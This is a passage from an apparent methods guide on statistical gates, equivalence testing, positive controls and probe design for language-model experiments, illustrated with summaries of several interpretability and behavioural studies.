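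Lang (2017), in *Is intermediately inspecting statistical data necessarily a bad research practice?*, points to group-sequential testing, the solution medical researchers use. They plan the number of looks at the data and apply a stricter significance threshold at each. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *Performing high‐powered studies efficiently with sequential analyses* adds that a planned look can also end a study when the predicted effect has become extremely unlikely to appear.

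A look that can only end the study without a claim never increases the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to make a claim. Instrument gates therefore don't use any of the 5% allowed for false positives. They reduce power, however, because a gate will sometimes stop a study that would have succeeded.

Planned interim looks at the data aren't worth the trouble for most experiments on open models, because the full run takes only minutes or hours. They are more useful when each trial is a long agent task or needs a human grader.

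### Why the data that passed a gate exaggerate the effect

Researchers who continue only after a significant result will, on average, overestimate the effect. Suppose the phrase raises the rate from 20% to 25%, and the study has 294 responses per condition. The study passes the gate about 31% of the time, and studies that pass show an average rise of about 9 points, nearly twice the true rise. If the true rise is 10 points, the average among studies that pass is about 11. The estimate is unbiased if researchers report it whether or not the gate passes, but it is too high on average if they use it only after a pass, for instance to plan the size of the probe study.

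In *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, Shen and Li (2026) trained language models to write short memory notes for an agent playing text-based cooking games, and chose the best version by its success on 45 validation games. When the agent needed the facts soon after seeing them, the chosen model won 26.7% of the validation games. On 90 test games that the researchers opened once, it won 3.3%, no more than the untrained model.

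After choosing this version, Shen and Li trained it again from two other random starting points. These models won 8.9% and 22.2% of the validation games, and 15.6% and 12.2% of the test games, so their average fell only slightly, from about 16% to 14%. They hadn't selected these models for their validation scores, so the smaller drop suggests that selection caused much of the first model's drop, though 45 games are few enough that chance could have had a large effect.

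Shan prepared a separate set of confirmation inputs and kept them inaccessible until the candidates and layers were fixed. Of 36 candidates, five passed in the first half of the data, and only one passed again. Of the other four, two no longer met the accuracy requirement and two failed the corrected significance test.

The behavioural test in the expert-phrase study can serve as both gate and confirmatory test, because the researchers registered it and will report it either way. But to estimate the size of the effect after passing the gate, they should measure it on new questions. The same applies if they select the questions on which the phrase changed the answer, since some of those changes will be accidents that don't recur when the wording varies slightly.

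### Five gates for a study of personas

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) adopted strict gates after three failures in earlier versions of the project. The original study used metrics that could not detect the subtle behaviours it was studying, and the researchers signed its plan on the day they collected the data. A later run used six models when the design allowed two. Its plan was unsigned and full of placeholders, and the run went ahead although a check had shown that the tasks were too easy or too hard. A proposed test of the analysis software generated artificial results that matched the expected finding, and the analysis script would have treated them as real data.

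The new study compared four system prompts. One had no persona, two described software engineers and one described a research librarian. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each attempted 12 programming tasks five times under every prompt, which gave 480 responses.

| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The program reads the models from a locked file and stops if their number differs from the design. A request to add one needs a signed amendment. |
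| Signature | No calls to the models until the plan is complete, the file hashes match and an external signature is at least 24 hours old. |
| Difficulty | Tasks with pass rates outside the planned range block the run. |
| Variance | The measured variation between repeated runs determines how many runs each condition gets. |
| Run discipline | The settings stay fixed, nobody reads responses during collection, and the logs carry checksums. |

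An AI agent carried out the run. According to the gate log, it did not call the models until the plan was signed, and it stopped again when a setting did not match the signed plan. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't verify the signature from the published files.

The difficulty gate had a less clear outcome. Both models solved nearly every task, and the researchers could not make the tasks hard enough without making them artificially adversarial. Before the run, they signed an amendment that dropped correctness as a main outcome. The change was legitimate, but it meant the study could not show a persona improving correctness. The study could still detect harm, and with the librarian persona, the share of tests that Claude's code passed fell from 92% to 67%, partly because 12 of 60 responses contained no code.

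The variance gate addressed the number of runs, but the number of tasks limited the evidence more. The registered analysis, which assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task, gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness. When Salomon and colleagues allowed that effect to differ between tasks in an exploratory check, the p-value rose to 0.116. Ten of the 12 responses without code came from two tasks, so running each task five times added much less evidence than one would expect from the number of runs.

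Two problems with the instrument passed all five gates. One task's prompt contained notes that gave away part of the hidden tests, and six GPT-5.5 responses came back empty after reaching the length limit. Checking that hashes match can't reveal such faults, so a scoring gate should also include reading the prompts and a few complete pilot responses.

### Three failed gates in a small transformer

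In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect in simulated worlds. In some of these worlds, the correlation in the data runs opposite to the true causal effect. Xun had already found that the model follows the correlation, even though a linear probe can recover the causal structure from its activations. The new study tested whether an intervention could make the model act on that information. Before collecting the data for each stage, Xun archived hashed files containing the thresholds, the next step for each outcome and the sentence the paper would print.

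All three first-stage gates failed. The gate for linking internal features to behaviour required at least 25 of 50 worlds in which the behavioural change was large enough to measure, and only 11 qualified. The other 39 worlds were unmeasurable, so they provide little evidence for or against Xun's conclusion that the link does not exist. This gate is better understood as a test of the instrument.

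The next gate required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the features from two kinds of evidence, and the observed values were between 0.061 and 0.068. The threshold was too high, because even features from within the same family of worlds had an average similarity of only 0.431. The observed values would probably have failed a more sensible threshold too. Trying a threshold on a positive control first would show whether a real effect could pass it.

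The last of the three gates required a probe to work on new kinds of worlds. The probe separated the families it was trained on with an AUROC of 0.962, but scored 0.366, below chance, on the worst new family. Each failure triggered a branch that Xun had written in advance, and together the branches shifted the work from reading the information out with probes towards intervening on the activations.

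At first the interventions worked. At the best location, transplanting activations from a version of the input without the misleading evidence restored 89% of the missing behavioural change. Xun then built a system that had to recognise the difficult worlds by itself and add a correction. To pass, the system had to reduce a measure of the model's remaining error to 0.08 or less, but the measure stayed at 0.382.

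The correction never ran, because the detector meant to trigger it did not fire on any of the 2,400 responses from the difficult worlds. The log initially recorded, wrongly, that the correction had changed behaviour without helping. The instrument gates should include a count of how often an intervention runs.

Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and applied the correction every time. The error fell to 0.264, still more than three times the limit. The branch written for this result ruled out the planned follow-up experiment, and Xun did not run it.

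The three early failures redirected the study but did not end it. This was reasonable because they concerned possible methods, while the criterion for final success stayed at 0.08. A study of a behavioural hypothesis cannot switch methods in this way, because a different measurement would test a different claim. The last rule, which did end the work, was the hardest to keep because another attempt would have taken very little computing. The experiment without the detector had taken about nine minutes on one graphics card.

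## Reading the result at the gate: no effect, too little data or a failed instrument

Suppose the expert-phrase study reaches its behavioural gate and the test gives a p-value of 0.30. The phrase may have no effect large enough to matter, or the study may have been too small to detect one. The measurement may also have failed, perhaps because the parser misreads half the replies. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) points out that, in physiological measurements, a failed measurement and an absent effect produce the same number. Researchers should respond differently in each case, so they need a rule for telling the cases apart. The table gives one, which should be read from the top.

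| Situation | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument failed | A check in the plan fails, such as a positive control or the parser's agreement with human readers. | Repair the instrument and test on new data. Do not interpret the old result, even if it is significant. |
| Effect shown | The checks pass and the registered test meets its criterion. | Continue to the next stage. |
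| Effect negligible | The checks pass, the test misses its criterion, and the interval for the effect lies inside the equivalence margin. | Stop and report that any effect is smaller than the margin. |
| Too few data | The checks pass, the test misses its criterion, and the interval extends beyond the margin. | Run the extension if the plan contains one. Otherwise stop and report an inconclusive result. |

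The extension has to be in the plan because it gives the researchers a second chance at a significant result. If they add an equal batch of data whenever the first test is not significant, and use the 5% threshold both times, the false positive rate rises to about 8%. A threshold of 2.9% for both tests keeps it at 5%. The plan for the expert-phrase study has no extension, so after an inconclusive result the researchers would have to register a new study with new questions.

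*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested whether a written rules file restrains coding agents, registered a similar rule. A hypothesis counts as supported if the 95% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, refuted if the interval lies inside a band fixed beforehand, and inconclusive otherwise. The rule gives no verdict with fewer than 20 observations. If every pair of runs gives the same result in both conditions, the interval has zero width and would fit inside any band, so the plan treats that case as inconclusive.

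A result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Suppose that, out of 1,100 questions, the model gives in on 70 only when the phrase is present and on 40 only when it is absent. The p-value is below 0.01, but the increase is 2.7 points, with a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 4.3. Under the registered plan, this result supports the claim and activation capture goes ahead, but the researchers would have to report that the effect is smaller than the 5 points they said would matter. Researchers who would not want to examine a model's activations for so small an effect should state in the plan that such a result ends the study.

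### Testing whether an effect is negligible

A p-value of 0.30 can't show that an effect is negligible. That claim needs an equivalence test or a similar interval-based method, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform. The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one tests whether researchers can reject a true difference of −5 points or lower, and the other whether they can reject one of +5 points or higher. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

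This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The overall error rate stays at 5%, since the true difference can't be below −5 and above +5 at the same time. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose observed difference is *d*, with *n* independent responses per condition, the interval is approximately

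$$d \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With rates near 20% and 500 responses per condition, the interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the observed difference. If the observed difference is zero, the interval runs from −4.2 to +4.2, which is inside the margin, so the effect counts as negligible. If it is 1.5 points, the interval runs from −2.7 to +5.7, which crosses the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 150 responses per condition, the interval extends 7.6 points on either side, and even an observed difference of zero is inconclusive.

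| Responses per condition | Half-width of the 90% interval | Observed differences that count as negligible | Chance of this verdict if the true difference is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.6 points | None | 0% |
| 500 | 4.2 points | Below 0.8 points | 26% |
| 1,100 | 2.8 points | Below 2.2 points | 80% |

So 500 responses are fewer than they seem. If the phrase does nothing at all, such a study will still end inconclusively about three times in four. The requirement also grows as the true difference approaches the margin, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out. For a true rise of 2.5 points, 80% power takes roughly 3,300 responses per condition. (The paper's own formula for a true difference of zero delivers about 60% power instead of the intended 80%, because it allows for estimates that miss the margin on one side only.)

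When both conditions use the same questions, the width of the interval depends instead on how often the two answers differ. In the earlier example, 60 answers changed in one direction and 40 in the other. The difference is 1.8 points with a 90% interval of about 0.3 to 3.3, so the effect is negligible by the study's own standard, although researchers might be tempted to call it "marginal" because the p-value is 0.057.

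### Why the margin has to come first

Researchers can make any result pass an equivalence test if they choose the margin afterwards. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their sub-networks. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. The researchers also included a different kind of router as an example of a real difference, and its 90% interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025. That interval extends beyond the 0.03 margin, but even this difference would have counted as negligible under the widest margin they report, 0.05.

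*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin of 5 points by comparing it with the gap of 30 to 48 points between its two groups of models. It also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Reporting several margins shows readers how much the result depends on the choice, but researchers still have to base the verdict on one of them.

Researchers who registered no margin can report the smallest effect that their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for each of its registered nulls and calls the results exclusion bounds, to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. One null excludes effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more. Another, which the paper calls inconclusive, excludes only effects above 0.427. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of automatic transcription, also reports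 a bound and describes it as post hoc. Readers can compare such bounds with the largest effect they would consider negligible.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. When rates are near 20%, this equals 12.9 percentage points with 150 responses per condition, 7.1 with 500 and 4.8 with 1,100.

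*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends including this number in the sentence reporting the null. For the expert-phrase study with 500 responses, researchers could write: "We found no significant increase, in a test with 80% power to detect an increase of 7.1 points." The paper's checklist also advises calculating the detectable effect before a large run, using the variation measured in a pilot. If no feasible sample could detect an effect that matters, the researchers need a better instrument, and running the study would waste compute.

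The minimum detectable effect has to be calculated for the design that was used. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail without an error message, lists six null results with minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 points and warns that none of them shows equivalence. For one control the figure is 17 points, yet the published 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5. The larger figure was probably calculated as if the two sets of runs were independent, although they used the same tasks. Once the data exist, the interval is a better guide to which effects a null result rules out, because it reflects the observed variation.

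### Positive controls for a behavioural test

None of these calculations can detect a broken instrument. If the program that builds the prompts leaves out the expert phrase, the two conditions are identical, and a large study will find a difference near zero with a very narrow interval. A positive control would reveal the fault. Seo and colleagues found that "we think" lowered accuracy by 0.29, so the researchers could run that wording through the same program, parser and test. If it has no effect either, something is probably wrong with the set-up.

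A control this strong shows only that the instrument can register a large effect. To check its sensitivity near 5 points, the researchers could use "we think" on a random sixth of the questions and the ordinary wording on the rest. If "we think" works as well on Gemma as it did in the earlier study, the average shift across all the questions should be just under 5 points. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* had no such check. Its positive controls passed and its analysis of individual participants gave a clear null result, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

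Panossian found no effect of a theory's format on the programs that models build from it, and then ruled out two specific artefacts. But Panossian had not registered or run a positive control, and acknowledges that the smallest effect the instrument could have detected is therefore unknown.

A positive control overturned a null result in an experiment on copying activations between prompts. A researcher wanted to know whether the internal state a model forms while reading a description of a skill is enough to produce the skill. The researcher recorded activations from a prompt that contained the description and copied them into a run on a prompt without it. At first the skill seemed to transfer 54.2% of the time in one case, but the program had matched the wrong token positions and was copying activations from a worked example that included the answer. With the positions corrected, the skill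 never appeared, whichever layers the researcher copied. This looked like strong evidence that the skill is not stored at those positions.

The researcher then ran a control known to work, in which changing the model's internal representation of France to China makes it name Beijing as the capital instead of Paris. When the answer came a few tokens after the copied text, as it did in the skill test, the control failed in all four trials. It succeeded in all four only when the researcher copied every layer and read the next token, which amounts to copying the answer.

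The control probably failed because the researcher copied vectors only at the positions the two prompts had in common. "France" and the skill description both came earlier, so the model could still use the original text there. The researcher withdrew the null result and concluded that no experiment of this design could transfer such information. That conclusion may be too strong, because the vectors at later tokens also carry information from earlier ones, and four trials are very few. But the failed control alone makes the null result on skills uninterpretable.

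### Floors, ceilings and scoring errors

The difficulty gate guards against floor effects, where a model almost never gives in, and ceiling effects, where it almost always does. A rise in the rate of giving in from 20% to 25% multiplies the odds by 1.33. The same multiplication raises a 1% rate to only 1.33%.

An equivalence test makes the problem worse. Rates near zero vary little, so with 500 responses per condition the 90% interval extends only about 1 percentage point on either side of the estimate. The test will almost always find the effect negligible. That will be true of these questions, but it isn't evidence about questions on which the model can be swayed.

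Scoring errors shrink real effects. If a parser misclassifies 30% of replies at random, in both directions, a true rise from 20% to 25% becomes an observed rise from 38% to 40%. Neither the interval nor the p-value would show that three-fifths of the effect had been lost, so the study depends on the scoring gate to catch the problem.

### Three verdicts in an economy of agents

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) registered three possible verdicts for experiments on small groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. "Pass" meant that the main results fell within numerical bands set in advance. "Clean negative" meant that the instrument worked but the results missed the bands by more than noise could explain. Any other outcome was "cannot answer", or "capped", and the report then had to say which gate was responsible and what would remove the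 obstacle.

The first prediction was about agents betting against each other with different information about the same event. In theory, the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates should equal the difference in their information. The largest deviation was 0.0457 nats (a unit of information), within the permitted 0.05, and the other main predictions about the market also passed.

For the second prediction, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. A reward drew them towards position 12 and a control bonus towards position 0. The theory predicts how far from position 0 the group will end up, but only while the agents stay spread out, so Qian required a variance of at least 5.31 in six of the nine conditions. The agents crowded together in every condition, and the highest variance was 1.41. The verdict was "capped", and it applied to the whole experiment because a pass required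 both predictions.

This was not a clean negative, because the situation the theory describes never arose. The agents had shown that they understood the game in a preliminary gate, which cost $8.76 and served as a positive control. All four groups settled exactly on position 0 when only the bonus was present, and at or next to position 12 when only the reward was. Two earlier attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model had ended for other reasons. In one, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.63, below the required 3. In the other, the agents scattered as though they could not read the payoffs.

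Qian concludes that the theory's conditions may not occur in any group of language models at the capability levels tested. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models in closely related games. The game also rewarded agents for sharing a position with their neighbours, which encourages crowding.

The gates also detected a scoring failure. In the first run of the betting market, the program could read only 36% of the bets, because many agents reached their token limit before answering. It replaced the rest with equal bets on every outcome, and these replacements produced the run's apparent pattern of wealth. Qian changed the output format, registered the change and collected new data for the parts that had failed a gate, but left the parts that had passed unchanged, whether or not they favoured the predictions.

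### Two nulls about introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept before its own output could have given it away. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

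An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B with two concepts, five strengths and two prompt formats. The model had no successes in 400 trials and made no false reports in 80 controls. At low strengths it wrote coherently but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Other layers and intermediate strengths gave no successes either. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains Claude.

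If the 400 trials were independent, they would exclude a success rate above about 0.7%. But the trials covered only two concepts, and most used strengths that may have been wrong for the model. If a model always recognised one concept in five and never the others, its overall success rate would be 20%, but two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time. The researcher also had to store the model's weights at reduced precision, and had no positive control to show that the set-up could produce a success on Llama.

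Other researchers have since supplied something close to one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. Both often detected injections and sometimes named the right concept, with no false reports in 80 controls. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), that Llama was the same 3.1 405B. The failed replication therefore probably reflects its set-up more than the model, though it shows that the effect is easy to miss. The original claim was about Claude, so the replication could not have refuted it. It could only have counted against the broader idea that all large models trained as assistants can introspect.

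Ferrara (2026) reports a more informative null result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a model to report such alterations, and it correctly classified all 100 real and 100 sham trials in the same procedure.

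Even this null result doesn't rule out a weak sensitivity. The interval could be this narrow only if the models' answers rarely differed between real and sham trials, and one Qwen model gave the same answer every time. That model's stated confidence did differ between the two kinds of trial, with an AUROC of 0.647. A yes-or-no question can't reveal a sensitivity too weak to change the answer. The positive control doesn't show that the procedure would detect a weak ability either, because it had been trained to a perfect score. Ferrara therefore limits the claim to what models report in words.

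### Near misses

In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) stopped part of a study over a difference of 0.0002. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Kato measured miscalibration without knowing the right answers, by looking for contradictions, such as probabilities for "this article is about sports" and "this article is not about sports" that do not add up to one.

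Kato used a pilot with 200 items per dataset to decide which of eight combinations of system and dataset would go on to the main study. A combination continued if a cautious lower bound on its miscalibration was above zero, or if a rougher estimate exceeded both the noise between repeated calls and a fixed threshold. For a commercial system called Jev on a set of encyclopedia entries, the lower bound was zero and the rougher estimate was 0.0128, just below the threshold of 0.013. Kato therefore did not collect the main data, which would have taken about 33 minutes at the pilot's speed.

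The case for a waiver is about as strong here as in any study. Kato derived the threshold from simulations with four categories and describes it as only a guide for real data, and this dataset has 14 categories. Kato also rounded the threshold to three decimals, so the exact value may have been below 0.0128. The pilot used separate items, so admitting an eighth combination would not have biased the main test. It would only have required dividing the 5% error allowance by eight instead of seven. Because of the stop, readers can't learn from the study whether Jev is miscalibrated on these entries.

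On the other hand, every threshold has near misses, including the lower one a waiver puts in its place. Researchers who let p-values up to 0.06 through a 5% gate are using an unwritten 6% gate. Waivers also tend only to turn failures into passes. Qian's deviation of 0.0457 was fairly close to the limit of 0.05, but nobody would suggest treating that pass as a failure. Kato's rougher estimate was also biased upwards, so the true value was probably further below the threshold than it looked.

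The arguments against waivers are decisive at a gate that determines whether a claim succeeds, because a waiver there directly raises the false positive rate. Kato's gate only determined where to spend effort, so a dated amendment before the main collection would have been legitimate if the paper disclosed it. Keeping the stop was simpler, and readers didn't have to take anything on trust. All seven combinations that continued turned out to be miscalibrated. Kato mentions the eighth alongside them, and readers need to know about it because the gate stopped the combination least likely to give a positive result.

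Researchers worried about a near miss can avoid arguing over it later by deciding in advance what to do. They could set the threshold at 0.029 and commit to collecting a second batch of equal size if the first p-value falls between 0.029 and 0.10, then test all the data together at 0.029. This keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

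## Rules for a probe study, after a passed gate or after a null

Researchers may begin a probe study once they have the result of the behavioural test. If the test supported the claim, they can study how the effect arises inside the model. If it did not, they can register a different question and test it on new data, but this does not change the original result.

In the expert-phrase study, a passed gate means that the phrase changes some answers, and a probe might show what distinguishes the questions whose answers change. If that probe fails, the behavioural result is unaffected. After a null, there is no effect to explain. The researchers might still want to know whether the model encodes how much expertise a user claims, and they may search the saved activations for ideas. But they have to test any idea on questions and wordings not used in the search, and the paper has to report the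 null alongside the new result.

### A new question after a stop

Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, followed these steps after a failed gate, although that gate concerned saving computation rather than a behavioural effect. A looped language model passes its input through the same block of layers several times, so stopping early saves computation. Ouro-1.4B, one such model, makes four passes and has a built-in mechanism for deciding when to stop. Pagadala trained a probe to make that decision instead, using nine simple features such as the model's confidence in its current answer.

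Each method could use any setting whose estimated accuracy loss was at most 1 percentage point. To pass, the probe had to save at least 2 percentage points more of the passes than the built-in mechanism. It saved 2.4 points less, and the study stopped.

In an analysis labelled exploratory, Pagadala then found that the order reversed under a stricter rule, which also required the upper confidence bound on the accuracy loss to be at most 1 point. Pagadala wrote a new protocol around the stricter rule, fixed every setting using the development data, and opened a sealed test set of 8,517 questions once. The program created a marker file before reading the results and would not run if the file already existed. This check blocked a second run that Pagadala later started by mistake.

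| Rule for choosing settings | Probe's lead on development data | Probe's lead on sealed data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss at most 1 point | −2.4 points | −2.2 points (−2.6 to −1.8) |
| Upper bound also at most 1 point | +5.3 points | +5.3 points (+4.9 to +5.7) |

The old verdict held on the sealed data, and the paper reports it next to the new one. The new data make it very unlikely that the reversal was luck, but they can't show that the stricter rule is the right one. Pagadala chose that rule after seeing the probe win under it. An independent reason to prefer the stricter rule is that settings chosen under the looser one lost more than the permitted 1 point in five of six cases on the sealed data.

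However, the comparison under the stricter rule is uneven, because the probe lost 0.39 points of accuracy on average and the built-in mechanism lost only 0.08. The probe saved more partly because it used more of the accuracy loss it was allowed. A rule with no training, which stops when the answer probabilities barely change between passes, did about as well as the probe, with a difference of 0.1 points (interval −0.4 to +0.7). Pagadala therefore claims that the rule for choosing settings can determine which method wins, not that the probe is a better way to stop.

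### What the probe plan has to fix

Suppose the expert phrase passed its gate, and the researchers now want to know whether the model's activations on prompts without the phrase predict which answers the phrase will change. They would register the hypothetical plan below before running the model on any of the new questions.

| Field | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Activations from the prompt without the phrase predict which answers the phrase will change, better than simple cues do. |
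| Data | 5,000 new eligible questions, 1,000 of them sealed. The analysis uses those on which the model resists the user when the phrase is absent. |
| Label | 1 if the model gives in once the phrase is added, 0 if it still resists. |
| Layers | The output of every third layer, 14 in all. |
| Token position | The last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. |
| Probe family | Logistic regression. |
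| Regularisation | A penalty on large weights, chosen from eight listed values by cross-validation within the training data. |
| Split | Questions from the same template, or about the same fact, stay on the same side. |
| Metric | AUROC. |
| Baselines | A classifier on word counts, a probe on the average input embedding, and the probability that the model gives to the false option. |
| Rule for the layer | The shallowest layer within 0.005 of the best AUROC on the development data. |
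| Criterion | On the sealed questions, the 95% interval for the probe's lead over each baseline lies above zero. |

The probability that a model gives the false option is an important baseline. A model that already gives that option a probability of 45% is easily moved to choose it, and researchers can see this without a probe.

Under the plan, if the model resists on 800 of the sealed questions and the phrase changes 8% of those answers, the study has only 64 positive cases. The AUROC of a probe with no signal would then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the study would miss a small lead.

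It is easy to write code that records activations at the wrong token position. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, report that an earlier version of their program kept recording after the model had started to answer, so the captured vectors included its output. They fixed the error and added an automatic test for it. *Excess Separability*, which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, bars activations recorded after the answer from its main analysis, because a probe trained on them may detect how well the model does on a question rather than whether it has seen the question before.

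Vectors from the same prompt resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had an average of about 185 vectors per question for one model. They kept each question's vectors on the same side of the split and chose the penalty using only the training questions. They also published results for all three layers they examined. The layer in the main text scored 0.836, slightly below the best at 0.838, so they did not simply report the highest number.

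The layer rule needs a way to break ties. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), probes on one task reached perfect accuracy at several consecutive layers, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed. In one small model, deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance at one of the tied layers and none at the other. Jiang therefore always took the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

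### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The permutation test described earlier needs many shuffles. Ghosh and colleagues used 20, which can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048.

A shuffled label has no pattern, so no probe can predict it on new data. A control task does have a pattern, but a probe can learn it only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea while probing ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They then defined

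$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large network can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Researchers who don't choose between the two measures in advance can therefore report either layer as the one that represents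 parts of speech.

Suppose the researchers got a null result instead and now ask whether the model encodes claimed expertise, using ten wordings for experts and ten for beginners. A control task would give each wording a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, it may be recognising the wordings one by one. The researchers can rule this out by testing only on wordings kept out of the training data. A good score then has to come from something the expert wordings have in common, because memorising the training wordings doesn't help. With enough wordings, this split is a stronger safeguard than a control task.

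### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of handicapping a probe so that it can't learn the task. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation *R* and a label *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe *q* can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so it gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. The better the probe predicts, the closer this bound is to the true value, so a deliberately weak probe gives a worse estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing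 the answer.

The same argument creates a problem for probing in general. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. This is why, as noted earlier, a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the prompt.

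What survives is the comparison with a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues measure the gain, which is the information in the representation minus the information in a reduced version of it, *c*(*R*):

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

In their experiments, the baseline was a reduced version that kept each word's identity but dropped its context. The language model BERT gave a higher estimate than this baseline for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

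Selectivity has a further weakness. Accuracy on a control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, but it also depends on how easily the probe can recognise each word from the model's vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this in *Probing via Prompting* when they replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones and a neural-network probe's accuracy on a control task fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

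The dispute over which probe to use is easier to settle in a plan than in theory, because the choice depends on the claim. To claim that information is present, researchers should use whichever probe predicts best on the development data. To claim that it is available in a simple form, they should use a linear probe. In both cases they should report the gain over a baseline. Selectivity is useful for diagnosis but works poorly as a pass criterion.

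### Baselines that see only the input

An input embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer processes it. The average of a prompt's embeddings reflects which words the prompt contains but not their order. If a probe on this average does as well as a probe on a middle layer, the prompt's vocabulary is enough to explain the middle-layer result.

A probe on the input embedding of the last token alone is a check for errors in the data or prompts. If every prompt ends with the same token, this embedding never varies, so the probe must score exactly 0.5. Any other score means that something has leaked into the data or that the prompts end differently. Ghosh and colleagues required a score between 0.40 and 0.60, and excluded one combination of model and question set that scored 0.634.

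Text-only classifiers never use the model under study. A common one relies on TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to those that are rare in other prompts. *Excess Separability* also includes short sequences of characters, simple features such as length and punctuation, and how well a different language model predicts the text.

A baseline with too many features can be too weak. *Excess Separability* simulated data in which the probe had no real advantage and varied the number of features in the baseline. With 96 features, the probe appeared to beat the baseline 3% of the time. With 1,200, it appeared to win 99% of the time, because a classifier can't estimate that many weights well from a few hundred examples and the baseline's accuracy therefore fell from 65% to 57%. Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the probe.

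The baseline's score is also an uncertain estimate. One audit in *Excess Separability* gave a p-value of 0.0075 when the analysis treated the baseline as exact and 0.0745 when it included the baseline's variation. The plan above therefore sets its criterion on the difference between the probe and each baseline. The interval for that difference should come from resampling that refits both the probe and the baseline.

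### Controls for position

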